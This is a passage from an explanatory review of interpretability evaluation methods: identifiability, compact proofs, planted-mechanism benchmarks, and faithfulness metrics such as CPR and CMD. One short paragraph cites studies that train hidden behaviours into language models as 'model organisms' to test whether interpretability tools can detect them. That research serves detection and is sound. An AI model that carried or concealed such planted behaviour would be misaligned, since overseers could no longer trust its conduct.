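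The unstable latents also covered much the same region of activation space each time, even though their individual directions changed, just as you can give the same position on a map as distances north and east or as distances northeast and northwest. The region may therefore be identifiable even if the individual directions are not. Identifying the region is enough to reconstruct activations, but it doesn't justify treating each unstable latent as a separate concept that the model uses.

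### Explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes to make such ambiguity part of the reported result. Researchers would treat an explanation as an estimate, as a pollster treats a survey result, and would first state three choices: which questions about the network the explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure errors. The score of an explanation *e* is then

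*L*(*e*) = average over questions *q* of *D*(network's answer to *q*, answer implied by *e*)

where *D* measures the difference between the two answers. The explanation is identifiable if a single candidate has the lowest score. In the XOR example, the two labelings tie at zero if the questions cover only the four ordinary inputs. Adding the question about forcing the first neuron to 0 breaks the tie. Extra questions can never enlarge the set of perfect explanations, so nobody can make an explanation identifiable by asking less.

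If several candidate explanations tie, researchers should report all of them. They should also report how large the remaining error is, how much the result varies with the seed and the data, and which alternatives they have ruled out, such as that a random network would give the same result or that the information was already present in the input.

In the paper, probes on BERT, an older language model from Google, predicted whether film reviews were positive far better than guessing. But a statistical test could not distinguish their accuracy at any layer from that of probes on 100 randomized copies of BERT. A similar test on Pythia 160M partly supported the original finding. Probes recovered about 45% of the variation in places' coordinates from the model's initial representations of their names, before any layer had processed them. Probes on the final layers still did clearly better than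 probes on randomized ones, so the model had learned something about geography, but less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

Under this proposal, researchers can no longer expect a single answer. They could still choose questions that favor their preferred explanation, although readers would at least see which questions they chose. The hardest part, finding questions that would distinguish the candidate explanations in a large network, remains unsolved.

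### Narrowing the candidates or accepting several

Researchers could instead allow fewer explanations by permitting only linear alignment maps. This rules out the lookup tables in Sutter's proof and fits the common view that features are directions. However, it requires researchers to assume something about how networks store information, which is one of the things they hoped to discover, and they will miss any variable that a network stores non-linearly. Linear maps can also mislead, since Sutter and colleagues found that they sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task. Preferring simpler explanations doesn't guarantee a single answer either, because Méloux and colleagues found that a preference for sparse circuits still left several candidates.

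More varied inputs can also rule out candidate explanations. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a translation model whose training data include male doctors but no female doctors or other men. A neuron that makes the model choose the Spanish masculine article could mean "doctor" or "male", and only the first would suggest that the model infers gender from profession. Sentences about female doctors or men in other jobs would distinguish these meanings. This works when somebody has thought of the competing explanation.

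Another reply is that several explanations can be true at once. A description of a program's overall strategy is compatible with a description of its individual steps, and physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that have different basic quantities but make the same predictions. This is a good reason not to require a single explanation to serve every purpose. However, Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations with the same purpose and level of detail, so we can't reconcile the two labelings of the XOR network by saying that they describe different levels.

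A pragmatist could still accept either labeling if it predicts everything of interest. But explanations that agree on all tested cases may disagree on new ones, and people often want an explanation because they can't test every case.

### Ranking explanations by what they prove

Compact proofs can compare explanations without deciding which is uniquely correct. Researchers use an explanation to prove that a model achieves at least a certain accuracy. A good explanation should allow a short proof that guarantees high accuracy. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on 151 small transformers that each read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. The transformers' average accuracy was 99.92%.

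The model has about 16.8 million possible inputs, so one can prove its accuracy by running it on all of them. This takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and requires no understanding of how the model works. Gross and colleagues found that the model's attention head gives larger numbers more weight, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies the number it attends to.

They used this knowledge to shorten the proof. By separating the model's computation into its parts, they could check only sequences with at most three different numbers and draw conclusions about all the others. That reduced the work to about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer, and still guaranteed 95.3% accuracy. Using more of the explanation reduced the work another sixteenfold, but the best guarantee with that amount of work fell to about 70%.

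The guarantee fell because the explanation was only approximately right. The proof must assume the worst case for any part of the model the explanation doesn't cover, so leaving out something important lowers the guarantee. Among proofs that treated the attention pattern as a simple preference for larger numbers, the guarantee was higher for models that fit this description more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to assess any mechanistic explanation, whatever method produced it.

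Assuming the worst is also the main weakness of compact proofs. Small unexplained remainders usually cancel out in practice, but a proof can't assume they do without showing why. When Gross and colleagues separately approximated several matrices in their model, which had only one layer and one attention head, the possible error grew so much that the guarantee became useless. Compact proofs also require a formal definition of good performance, which is easy to write for a task like outputting the largest number but much harder for being honest.

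### Beating random sampling

The Alignment Research Center, a research organization that works on the theory of AI alignment, drops the demand for a strict proof and asks for a good estimate. Eric Neyman set out its standard in November 2025 in the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*. The simplest way to estimate a model's average output is to run it on *N* random inputs and take the mean. The expected squared error is then the variance of the outputs divided by *N*. A method based on an explanation should do at least as well for the same amount of computing:

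expected squared error ≤ variance / *N*, in about the time of *N* runs

The method must also be "mechanistic", meaning that it deduces its estimate from the structure of the network without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. The standard measures the error over many randomly chosen questions about the same network, to stop an explanation from just containing the answer.

The potential gain is largest for rare events. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The catastrophe then has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, and detecting it by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew the three conditions could estimate their probabilities separately, using about three million runs in total, and multiply the results. In a real network, somebody would first have to discover the conditions and establish that they were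 independent.

This standard does not require people to understand the explanation, which may be as large and unreadable as the network itself as long as an algorithm can use it. Two very different explanations would be equally acceptable if they led to equally good estimates. That may be enough for someone who wants to know how likely a model is to cause a disaster, but it would not help someone who wants to know why.

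So far, the approach has succeeded only on untrained networks. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, reports that by June 2026 the center had an algorithm that estimated the average output of random networks more efficiently than sampling. To apply the approach to trained models, researchers would still have to capture the structure that training adds and handle realistic inputs, such as the messages people send to a chatbot. Winer also acknowledges that the center has no clear definition of "mechanistic", so researchers still have to judge whether a method meets the standard in doubtful cases.

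## Test models whose inner workings are known in advance

If researchers build a network to carry out a particular algorithm, they know the correct explanation of how it works before they try any interpretability method on it. Barez and colleagues suggest such networks as a basis for shared benchmarks, although they leave open whether explanations of ordinary networks have an objective ground truth. Researchers have tried several versions of this idea, ranging from setting every weight in a network to generating artificial activations without one.

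### Compiling a program into a network

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, without training. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. Some operations change the value at each position separately, as neurons do, and others average values over selected positions, as attention heads do.

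One example program computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". It marks each token with 1 if it is "x" and 0 if it isn't, then averages the marks up to each position. For the input "xacx", the marks are 1, 0, 0, 1 and the output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

Tracr turns the program into a graph of operations, works out which values each variable can take, and translates each operation into a block of neurons or an attention head. It then assigns the blocks to layers so that every result is computed before a later block uses it, gives each variable its own dimensions in the activations, and fills in the weight matrices. Of the 14 numbers in this network's activations, twelve hold the input, one holds the mark and one holds the fraction. A method that searches for circuits should return one block of neurons and one attention head, and leave out two other blocks that do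 nothing.

In compiled networks, unlike trained ones, most weights and activations are zero and features don't overlap. Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled networks more realistic by training a projection that compresses the activations into fewer dimensions. The fraction program still worked with six dimensions instead of 14, and some of its variables came to share dimensions, as the superposition hypothesis predicts for ordinary networks.

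However, a compressed model of a number-sorting program reached nearly perfect accuracy while its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to those of the original compiled model. The compiled model used a separate dimension for each position a number could move to, whereas the compressed model seems to have stored the position as a single quantity. Training can therefore replace a planted mechanism as well as make it more natural, and in this case the original program no longer described exactly how the model worked.

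### Training a network to follow a circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) address this problem by checking the mechanism throughout training. The benchmark contains 86 small transformers, of which 85 implement Tracr programs and one implements a simplified version of the circuit for indirect object identification. Each began as an ordinary transformer with more attention heads than the program needed, and was trained in the usual way, by gradient descent.

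The training uses interchange interventions, the same swaps with which Méloux and colleagues tested explanations of finished networks. It works as follows:

1. Assign each step of the program to a component of the transformer, such as an attention head or one layer's neurons.
2. Pick two inputs, a base and a source. Run the program and the transformer on the source, and record the value of one step and the activations of its assigned component.
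3. Run both on the base, but insert the recorded values at that step and that component.
4. Adjust the transformer's weights to bring its output closer to the program's output.

Suppose the base is "xacx" and the source is "caxx", and we replace the base's marks with the source's in the fraction program. The program then averages the marks 0, 0, 1, 1 up to each position and returns 0, 0, 1/3, 1/2. The transformer must learn to return the same numbers, so its assigned neurons have to carry the marks and its later layers have to use them.

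These steps never test components without an assigned role, which Gupta and colleagues found often affected the output too. They therefore added a strict version of the intervention, which replaces an unassigned component's activations with those from the source and penalizes the transformer if it no longer gives the right answer for the base. They trained each transformer until it passed both kinds of test every time on held-out data.

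This rules out some of the ambiguity that Méloux and colleagues found in networks trained without such constraints, because a second route through the unassigned components would fail the strict test. Some ambiguity may remain, because when Gupta and colleagues set activations to zero instead of swapping them, some components outside the planted circuits affected the output. Many researchers consider zeroing unreliable, since it puts a network in a state it would never normally reach, but Gupta and colleagues accept that the planted circuits may not be entirely true.

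They then ran five methods for finding circuits on 16 of the networks. Each method ranks the connections in a network by importance. A method's score is the probability that it ranks a connection in the planted circuit above one outside it, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

ACDC and edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) did best, with no statistically significant difference between them. ACDC tries removing each connection in turn and keeps those whose removal changes the output enough. EAP-IG uses several gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection, which is much faster than patching them all. ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over the network's components. An earlier comparison, on circuits that people had found by hand, showed little difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing.

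Plain attribution patching, which uses a single gradient, did poorly. Gupta and colleagues noticed that the gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks to perfection. The low score may therefore have more to do with how they built these networks than with how well the method would work on others.

### Using board games

Board games let researchers train a network in the ordinary way and still know something about what it should represent. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced a transformer that learned Othello from lists of moves, without being given the rules or shown a board. Othello has simple rules but far too many possible games to memorize, so a network that reliably makes legal moves probably tracks the discs.

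Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used this network and a similar one for chess to test sparse autoencoders. The chess network had learned from 16 million human games and made a legal move 99.8% of the time. A simple program can work out the true position after every move, which gives a list of facts for an autoencoder to find. The chess list has 768 facts of the form "there is a white knight on f3", one for each combination of a square and a type of piece.

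The coverage score finds the single latent that best predicts each fact, as measured by F1, and averages these F1 scores over all facts. F1 combines precision (how often the fact is true when the latent is active) with recall (how often the latent is active when the fact is true). The reconstruction score takes every latent that indicates some fact with at least 95% precision, uses these latents together to fill in the board, and compares the result with the real position.

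| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder on a random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

These scores clearly separated trained networks from random ones, which the automated descriptions in Heap and colleagues' experiments often failed to do. The scores were also better for dictionaries with 8,192 latents than for those with 4,096, a difference that the usual measures of sparsity and reconstruction did not show. The probes show that nearly all the information about the board was available to the autoencoders. Together, the autoencoders' latents contained most of it, but a single latent seldom matched a single fact.

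That mismatch may come from the researchers' list rather than from the autoencoders. Researchers know the state of the board but not how the network represents it, so their list may divide the position up differently from the network. For example, the latents usually tracked facts such as "my king is pinned" rather than "the white king is pinned". Scoring by color would have counted such latents as wrong on half the moves, so Karvonen and colleagues used only activations from just before white's turn. A latent that tracks a useful pattern missing from the list would still get no credit.

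*Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that an Othello network has far more dictionary features active at once than a language model does, so an autoencoder design that suits one may not suit the other.

### Generating activations from a known dictionary

If the aim is only to test sparse autoencoders, researchers can do without a network and generate artificial activations from a known dictionary, as Korznikov and colleagues did with 3,200 features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, turned the idea into a standard benchmark with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. They generate each activation as

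*a* = *c*₁*d*₁ + *c*₂*d*₂ + … + *c*₁₆₃₈₄*d*₁₆₃₈₄ + *b*

where each *d* is the direction of one feature, each *c* is its strength in this activation, and *b* is a constant. Most of the strengths are zero, with about 34 features active on average. The benchmark also includes several properties that seem to make real features hard to recover:

- Unequal frequency: a few features are active in a large share of activations, while the rarest are active about once in 2,000.
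- Superposition: with about 21 times as many features as dimensions, the directions have to overlap. A typical feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its closest neighbor. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B would overlap about as much.
- Hierarchy: 10,880 of the features form 128 trees. Each tree has one feature at the top, then 4, 16 and 64 below it. A feature can be active only if its parent is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog", and two features with the same parent can't be active together.
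- Correlation: some features tend to occur together even when neither implies the other.

The recommended autoencoder has 4,096 latents, which is fewer than the number of features, because researchers assume the same is true of autoencoders for real language models. Training an autoencoder of this size takes 15 to 20 minutes on a single high-end chip.

The benchmark has two main scores. The first measures how closely the directions of the latents match those of the true features. It pairs latents with features one to one so that total similarity is as high as possible, then averages the absolute cosine similarity of the pairs. The second score measures whether latents fire when they should, by treating each latent as a detector for the true feature closest to it in direction and calculating the F1 for whether the two are active at the same time. An autoencoder can do well on one score and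 badly on the other, for instance if its latents point in the right directions but are active too often.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared five designs. Matryoshka autoencoders did best on both scores but were poor at reconstruction. Their training requires the first 128 latents to rebuild the activation as well as they can on their own, then the first 512, and so on, which encourages the early latents to represent common, general features. Matching pursuit autoencoders, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, gave the best reconstructions but matched the true features poorly. Two popular designs, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, came in between and scored about the same as each other.

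To find out why matching pursuit did so badly, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the number of dimensions while keeping the features the same. As the features overlapped more, matching pursuit reconstructed activations better but recovered the true features less well. It seems to use accidental overlaps between directions to rebuild activations without learning the features. On a real language model, researchers would have seen only the good reconstructions, because they couldn't control the overlap or check the learned features against the true ones.

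No sparse autoencoder design came close to a perfect score. The best score for matching the features' firings was about 0.88, whereas probes trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. Allowing more latents to be active raised recall but lowered precision. Every feature here is a direction by construction, so the failures can't be due to features that aren't directions, an explanation sometimes given for the failures of sparse autoencoders. The small dictionary is probably part of the cause, because an autoencoder with too few latents can reduce its error by mixing several features into one latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider this a fair test because they expect autoencoders for language models also to have too few latents.

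### Whether planted mechanisms are too clean

The main objection to all these tests is that a planted mechanism may be simpler than a learned one, so a method could do well on every planted mechanism and still fail on a language model. Each InterpBench network does only one task, whereas a language model's components serve many. SynthSAEBench includes several known complications, but nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly they are correlated. Real models may also have properties that nobody has thought to include.

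Researchers who build these tests reply that failing an easy test is strong evidence against a method, while passing only justifies trying the method on a harder one. Lindner and colleagues call their test "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that can't find the circuit in a tiny network won't give faithful results in a state-of-the-art language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso make a similar argument about autoencoders that fail when features really are directions.

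This answers the worry about false success well, but it assumes that the planted case is at least as easy for the method as the real one. A network can be simpler overall and still lack something the method relies on. The small gradients in InterpBench could be an example, since attribution patching relies on gradients.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) allows a direct check because it ran the same methods on a planted network and on ordinary language models, using indirect object identification as the task for both. The planted network's score is the probability described above, so higher is better. The correct circuits in ordinary models are not known, so their score measures how much the behaviour of the circuits differs from that of the full model across many circuit sizes, and lower is better.

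| Method | Planted network (higher is better) | GPT-2 small (lower is better) | Qwen 2.5 0.5B (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Attribution patching, values from another input | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Attribution patching, average values | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, applied to activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

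Exact patching did worse than a random ranking on the planted network but best of all the methods on GPT-2 small. Anyone who had used the planted network as a minimum test would have rejected exact patching. Across the ten methods with scores on both networks, the correlation between the two rankings is about zero, or about 0.35 without exact patching. EAP-IG, however, did well everywhere.

The disagreement could have causes other than the type of network. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow. The test on ordinary models also replaces everything outside a circuit with activations from another input, which favors methods that find circuits by making the same replacement. This could explain why attribution patching with average values ranked high on the planted network but much lower on GPT-2 small.

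Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closer to a fair comparison in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, because they scored circuits in much the same way on both kinds of network. They ran four methods on ten InterpBench tasks and on four tasks in ordinary language models. For nearly all the tasks, the score was how often a circuit gave the same answer as the full model on new prompts when activations from other prompts replaced everything outside the circuit. EAP-IG had the highest average on all ten InterpBench tasks but on only one of the four ordinary ones. A version of subnetwork probing that works on connections came first on two of the ordinary tasks, but on a third, predicting the letters of an acronym, it scored 33% while the other methods scored 83–86%.

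Many of these differences are small, and four tasks are too few for a reliable ranking. This score also doesn't show whether a method found the planted mechanism. On all ten planted tasks, EAP-IG's circuits reproduced the network's answers at least as well, on average, as the planted circuit of the same size.

Geng and colleagues also found that the circuit scoring higher on a standard measure of faithfulness did worse on new prompts in 8.7% of pairs of circuits from the planted networks and 18.0% of pairs from the ordinary models. A measure that seems reliable on planted networks may therefore be less reliable where people want to use it. The two groups of models also differ in task and size, so planting may not fully explain the difference.

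The evidence is more encouraging for sparse autoencoders. Results on SynthSAEBench's artificial data match four patterns found on real language models, where Matryoshka autoencoders do well on SAEBench despite poor reconstruction, matching pursuit autoencoders reconstruct well but do poorly on SAEBench, BatchTopK and JumpReLU autoencoders are nearly equal, and autoencoders do worse than probes. The artificial data are realistic enough that *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses them to check SAEBench's measures. However, researchers already knew these patterns when they built SynthSAEBench. The evidence would be stronger if the benchmark predicted something new that researchers later confirmed on language models.

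Training a hidden behaviour into a full language model can also make a test too easy for one interpretability method and too hard for another. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) found that more realistic ways of planting a behaviour often made it harder for interpretability methods to find. But in *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026), one method had more trouble finding planted behaviours when the training had damaged the model's general abilities.

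A failure on a planted mechanism counts against a method only if the cause of the failure would also be present in ordinary models. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) recommends using artificial benchmarks in this way, to diagnose models instead of ranking them. It concerns concept bottleneck models, which predict human-named concepts and then use them to predict a label. Researchers change one factor at a time to find what causes a result, and expect the result to carry over to real tasks that share the cause. By this standard, matching pursuit's failure on SynthSAEBench is worrying because it comes from overlapping features, which language models probably have too. Attribution patching's failure on InterpBench is much less worrying if it comes from unusually small gradients.

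## Measuring whether a circuit explains a behaviour

Without a planted circuit to compare against, researchers test whether a proposed circuit can produce the behaviour on its own. They replace the activations of everything outside the circuit with values that carry no useful information about the prompt, then measure how much of the behaviour remains.

### The faithfulness score

The usual measure is

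*f* = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅))

where *N* is the full network, *C* is the circuit and ∅ is the empty circuit, meaning the network with every component ablated. The function *m* measures the behaviour. For indirect object identification it is usually the average logit difference. A network with everything ablated may still slightly favor the right answer, and subtracting *m*(∅) stops the circuit from getting credit for that.

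Suppose the logit difference is 0.5 for the empty circuit and 4.5 for the full model. A circuit with a logit difference of 3.7 then scores (3.7 − 0.5) / (4.5 − 0.5) = 0.8. A circuit with a logit difference of 5.3 scores 1.2, which means it favours the right name more strongly than the full model does. This can happen when a circuit leaves out components that lower the logit difference, such as the few heads of this kind that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small.

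Whether 1.2 is a better score than 0.8 depends on what the circuit is for. Someone who wants the parts that help the model succeed should prefer 1.2. Someone who wants to know how the model actually behaves should regard the two circuits as equally wrong, since both are 0.2 away from 1. Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers had used the word "faithfulness" for both purposes, and that many studies mixed them. In MIB, they therefore use two scores:

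CPR = ∫₀¹ *f*(*C*ₖ) d*k*

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − *f*(*C*ₖ)| d*k*

Here *C*ₖ is the circuit a method produces when it may keep a share *k* of the network's connections. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best. If a method's circuits had a faithfulness of 1.2 at every size, its CPR would be 1.2 and its CMD 0.2. If they all had a faithfulness of 0.8, the CPR would drop to 0.8 but the CMD would still be 0.2.

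MIB measures *f* at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and joins the points with straight lines. Using many sizes means nobody has to pick a cutoff for how important a connection must be. Some methods select whole components instead of connections, so MIB counts a component as all of its outgoing connections, and part of a component as the same fraction of them.

A random ranking of connections gets a CMD of about 0.75. Random circuits recover almost nothing until they contain half the network, and this range of sizes contributes 0.5. The straight line from there to the full network contributes another 0.25.

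CPR has no upper limit, which makes it easy to misread. On indirect object identification in Gemma 2 2B, one version of EAP-IG had a CPR of 3.20, meaning that its circuits favored the right name, on average, about three times as strongly as the full model. Its CMD on the same task was 0.04. These scores must come from different circuits, because a curve with an average height of 3.2 is on average at least 2.2 away from 1, which would make the CMD at least 2.2. A method can therefore lead on both measures without finding any circuit that scores well on both.

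CPR and CMD can also rank methods in opposite orders. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compared a new method, JunTaLearner, with MAttr on twelve combinations of model and task. MAttr had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits overshot the full model. On CMD, which penalizes overshooting and where lower is better, MAttr averaged about 0.92 and JunTaLearner about 0.24.

### What MIB contains

MIB has four main tasks:

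- Indirect object identification, as in the sentence about Mary and John.
- Arithmetic: adding or subtracting numbers of up to two digits.
- Multiple-choice questions about colors, such as "A box is brown. What color is a box?" The prompt contains the answer, so the model only has to pick the right letter.
- ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren, in an easy and a challenging version.

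Mueller and colleagues chose the first two tasks because researchers had already studied them heavily. They chose the other two, which were less studied, because methods that everyone develops on the same narrow tasks may not work elsewhere.

The benchmark uses GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, plus a small network with a planted circuit, built like those in InterpBench. For each model, it leaves out most tasks the model can't do. GPT-2 small gets 92% of the indirect object prompts right but no more than 10% on any other task, so it is used only for the indirect object task.

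MIB pairs every prompt with a fixed counterfactual input. For a multiple-choice question, this may be the same question with the answers in a different order. MIB runs the model on the prompt but replaces the activations outside the circuit with those from the counterfactual input, which push the model towards the counterfactual's answer. If the circuit is good, the model still gives the original answer. The choice of counterfactual partly defines the task. For example, if the counterfactual replaces a name with a random one, the circuit only has to account for the model's preference for the right name over a random name.

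Researchers develop their methods on public data and then upload their circuits, which the leaderboard scores on hidden prompts. The hidden prompts for indirect object identification use names and objects that don't appear in the public data, so a circuit that works only for particular names won't score well. There are 1,000 hidden prompts for indirect object identification but only 50 for the color questions, so small differences between methods on the color questions mean little.

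### Which methods find the best circuits

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, give these CMD scores for Llama 3.1 8B on the hidden prompts (lower is better):

| Method | Indirect object | Arithmetic | Color questions | ARC, easy | ARC, challenging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, applied to inputs | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
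| EAP-IG, applied to activations | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Random ranking | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

All three methods do far better than chance, and they are nearly perfect on the two tasks that researchers had studied most. They do worst on the challenging science questions, which most closely resemble ordinary use. Mueller and colleagues concluded that EAP-IG generally works better than plain attribution patching. This was clearly true for Qwen on indirect object identification, but on the largest model plain attribution patching did about as well or better. They also found that circuits made of connections generally do better than circuits made of whole components, and that patching in activations from a counterfactual input generally works better than the other common replacements.

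BlackboxNLP, an annual workshop on interpreting language models, ran a competition on MIB in 2025. Three teams entered a total of eight circuit methods. Philipp Mondorf's team averaged the scores that several existing methods gave each connection, and reached the highest CPR on GPT-2 small, 2.43. Yaniv Nikankin's team recomputed each connection's score on random resamples of the training data and dropped connections whose effect kept switching between helpful and harmful. This method's CMD on indirect object identification was between 0.01 and 0.04 for all four models, but its CMD for Llama on the color questions was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain attribution patching. Nicolò Brunello's team scored whole paths from input to output. Their method's CMD on indirect object identification was 0.02 for GPT-2 small and 0.57 for Qwen.

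No team submitted results for every combination of model and task, and Arad and colleagues conclude that there was no clear winner. Many of the gains were small, such as an improvement in CMD from 0.03 to 0.02. The results support combining and filtering existing scores more than they support adopting any particular entry.

Other researchers have started to use the benchmark for new methods. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that a method called RelP had the best CMD on three of Llama's five tasks and the second best on the other two. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) also uses CPR and CMD, and its method performed about as well as the gradient-based ones. But *S^3martCirc* (2026) evaluates circuits in GPT-2 by their size, the drop in accuracy and the logit difference, so its results are not directly comparable. BlackboxNLP added a special track on reproducibility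 for its 2026 edition, and that year's challenge asked participants to recheck published findings, including against random and trivial baselines.

### Finding a variable with distributed alignment search

A circuit shows which components matter but not what information they hold. MIB's second track tests how well methods find where in an activation the model stores a named variable from an algorithm, such as the 1 carried when adding 12 and 9. Each test swaps the variable's value for its value from another input, in both the model and the algorithm. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps after which the model's output matches the algorithm's.

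The strongest of the methods that Mueller and colleagues tested is distributed alignment search (DAS). It works like this:

1. Rotate an activation into new coordinates, which loses no information, and choose a few coordinates to stand for the variable.
2. Swap in the values of these coordinates from a source input while the model runs on a base input, then rotate back.
3. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent until the model's answers match the algorithm's.

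Suppose the base is 12 + 9, which requires carrying a 1, and the source is 14 + 5, which doesn't. With the carry swapped, the algorithm gives 11 instead of 21. If the model also answers 11, the chosen coordinates behave like the carry. When there is only one coordinate, the swap is

*h*(new) = *h*(base) + (*v*·*h*(source) − *v*·*h*(base)) *v*

where *v* is a direction of length 1. The formula changes how far the activation extends along *v* and nothing else.

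MIB compares DAS with methods that learn which existing units to swap. The units are either individual numbers in the activation, which Mueller and colleagues call neurons, or the latents of a sparse autoencoder. The simplest baseline swaps the whole activation. The track also includes RAVEL, a set of prompts about cities, such as "Paris is on the continent of". These are the accuracies for Llama 3.1 8B, in percent, averaged over layers:

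| What is swapped | City's continent | Carried digit | Position of right answer | Letter of right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS coordinates | 75 | 54 | 77 | 94 |
| Selected neurons | 68 | 47 | 66 | 86 |
| Selected autoencoder latents | 64 | 38 | 58 | 80 |
| Whole activation | 53 | 35 | 46 | 77 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that sparse autoencoder features are no better than neurons for this purpose. Arad and colleagues list twelve comparisons across Gemma and Llama, using questions about cities, addition and color. The features' average score was lower than the neurons' in all twelve, by 1 to 12 points. In the best layer for each variable, the features scored higher three times, each time by one point.

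This result is strong evidence against the common argument that autoencoders are useful because they divide activations into more meaningful units than the raw numbers. DAS has an advantage because it learns new directions from labeled examples, but the methods for neurons and latents both used labels only to choose among existing units. The result is limited to the autoencoders and variables that Mueller and colleagues tested. None of these comparisons measures how well a method finds variables that nobody had thought of.

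In the 2025 competition, Lea Hirlimann's team improved on DAS by adding non-linear steps. For Llama, accuracy rose from 75% to 84% on continents and from 58% to 70% on countries, but didn't improve on carried digits. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough map can find variables that the model doesn't contain, as Sutter and colleagues had proved. It is mildly reassuring that a simpler version of the team's method did about as well, but neither version has passed a test on a network known to lack the variable.

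### How the choice of ablation changes the score

Faithfulness scores depend on how researchers ablate the rest of the model. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed this for the best-known circuit in the field. Researchers must decide, among other things, whether to ablate whole components or single connections, what to replace the original activations with, and whether to do so at every word or only at some. No two of seven earlier studies of language models made all the same choices.

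Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit for indirect object identification recovered 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. They ablated whole components by substituting average activations. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated the connections between components, which fits the original description of the circuit better, the typical score rose well above 100%. Substituting activations from a single other sentence lowered the scores, as did ablating at every word. Some combinations gave scores below 0%, meaning that the circuit gave the wrong name a higher logit than the right one.

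A circuit's score also depends on whether the percentage is calculated before or after averaging over prompts. If the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 2, their averages are equal and the circuit scores 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. On real prompts, Miller and colleagues found individual scores in the tens of thousands of percent, because the full model's logit difference was sometimes close to zero. A circuit can match the model on average but fail to match it on many individual prompts.

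Even when a circuit is planted in a network, which connections belong to it can depend on the type of ablation. Miller and colleagues showed this with a network compiled by Tracr to compute what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". One connection carries each token's position to the attention head, and this information is the same for every input of a given length. The connection therefore belongs in the circuit if ablation means setting it to zero, which destroys the information, but not if ablation means replacing its activation with one from another input, which changes nothing. Conmy and colleagues, who introduced ACDC, had marked search methods against the circuit defined by zero ablation, although the methods relied on replacing activations. When the ablations matched and every method scored connections, all three methods found the circuit perfectly.

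Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation helps define the task a circuit must perform. If ablated activations are set to zero, a circuit for indirect object identification must include whatever makes the model output a name at all. It only has to include whatever picks the right name if the activations are replaced with averages over similar sentences. Mueller and colleagues cite this finding as a reason to fix the counterfactual inputs in MIB. Fixing them makes scores comparable, which is an improvement over seven studies with seven procedures. But the scores still depend on the ablation, so a method that leads under MIB's ablation could fall behind under another.

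### Patching a direction that the model does not use

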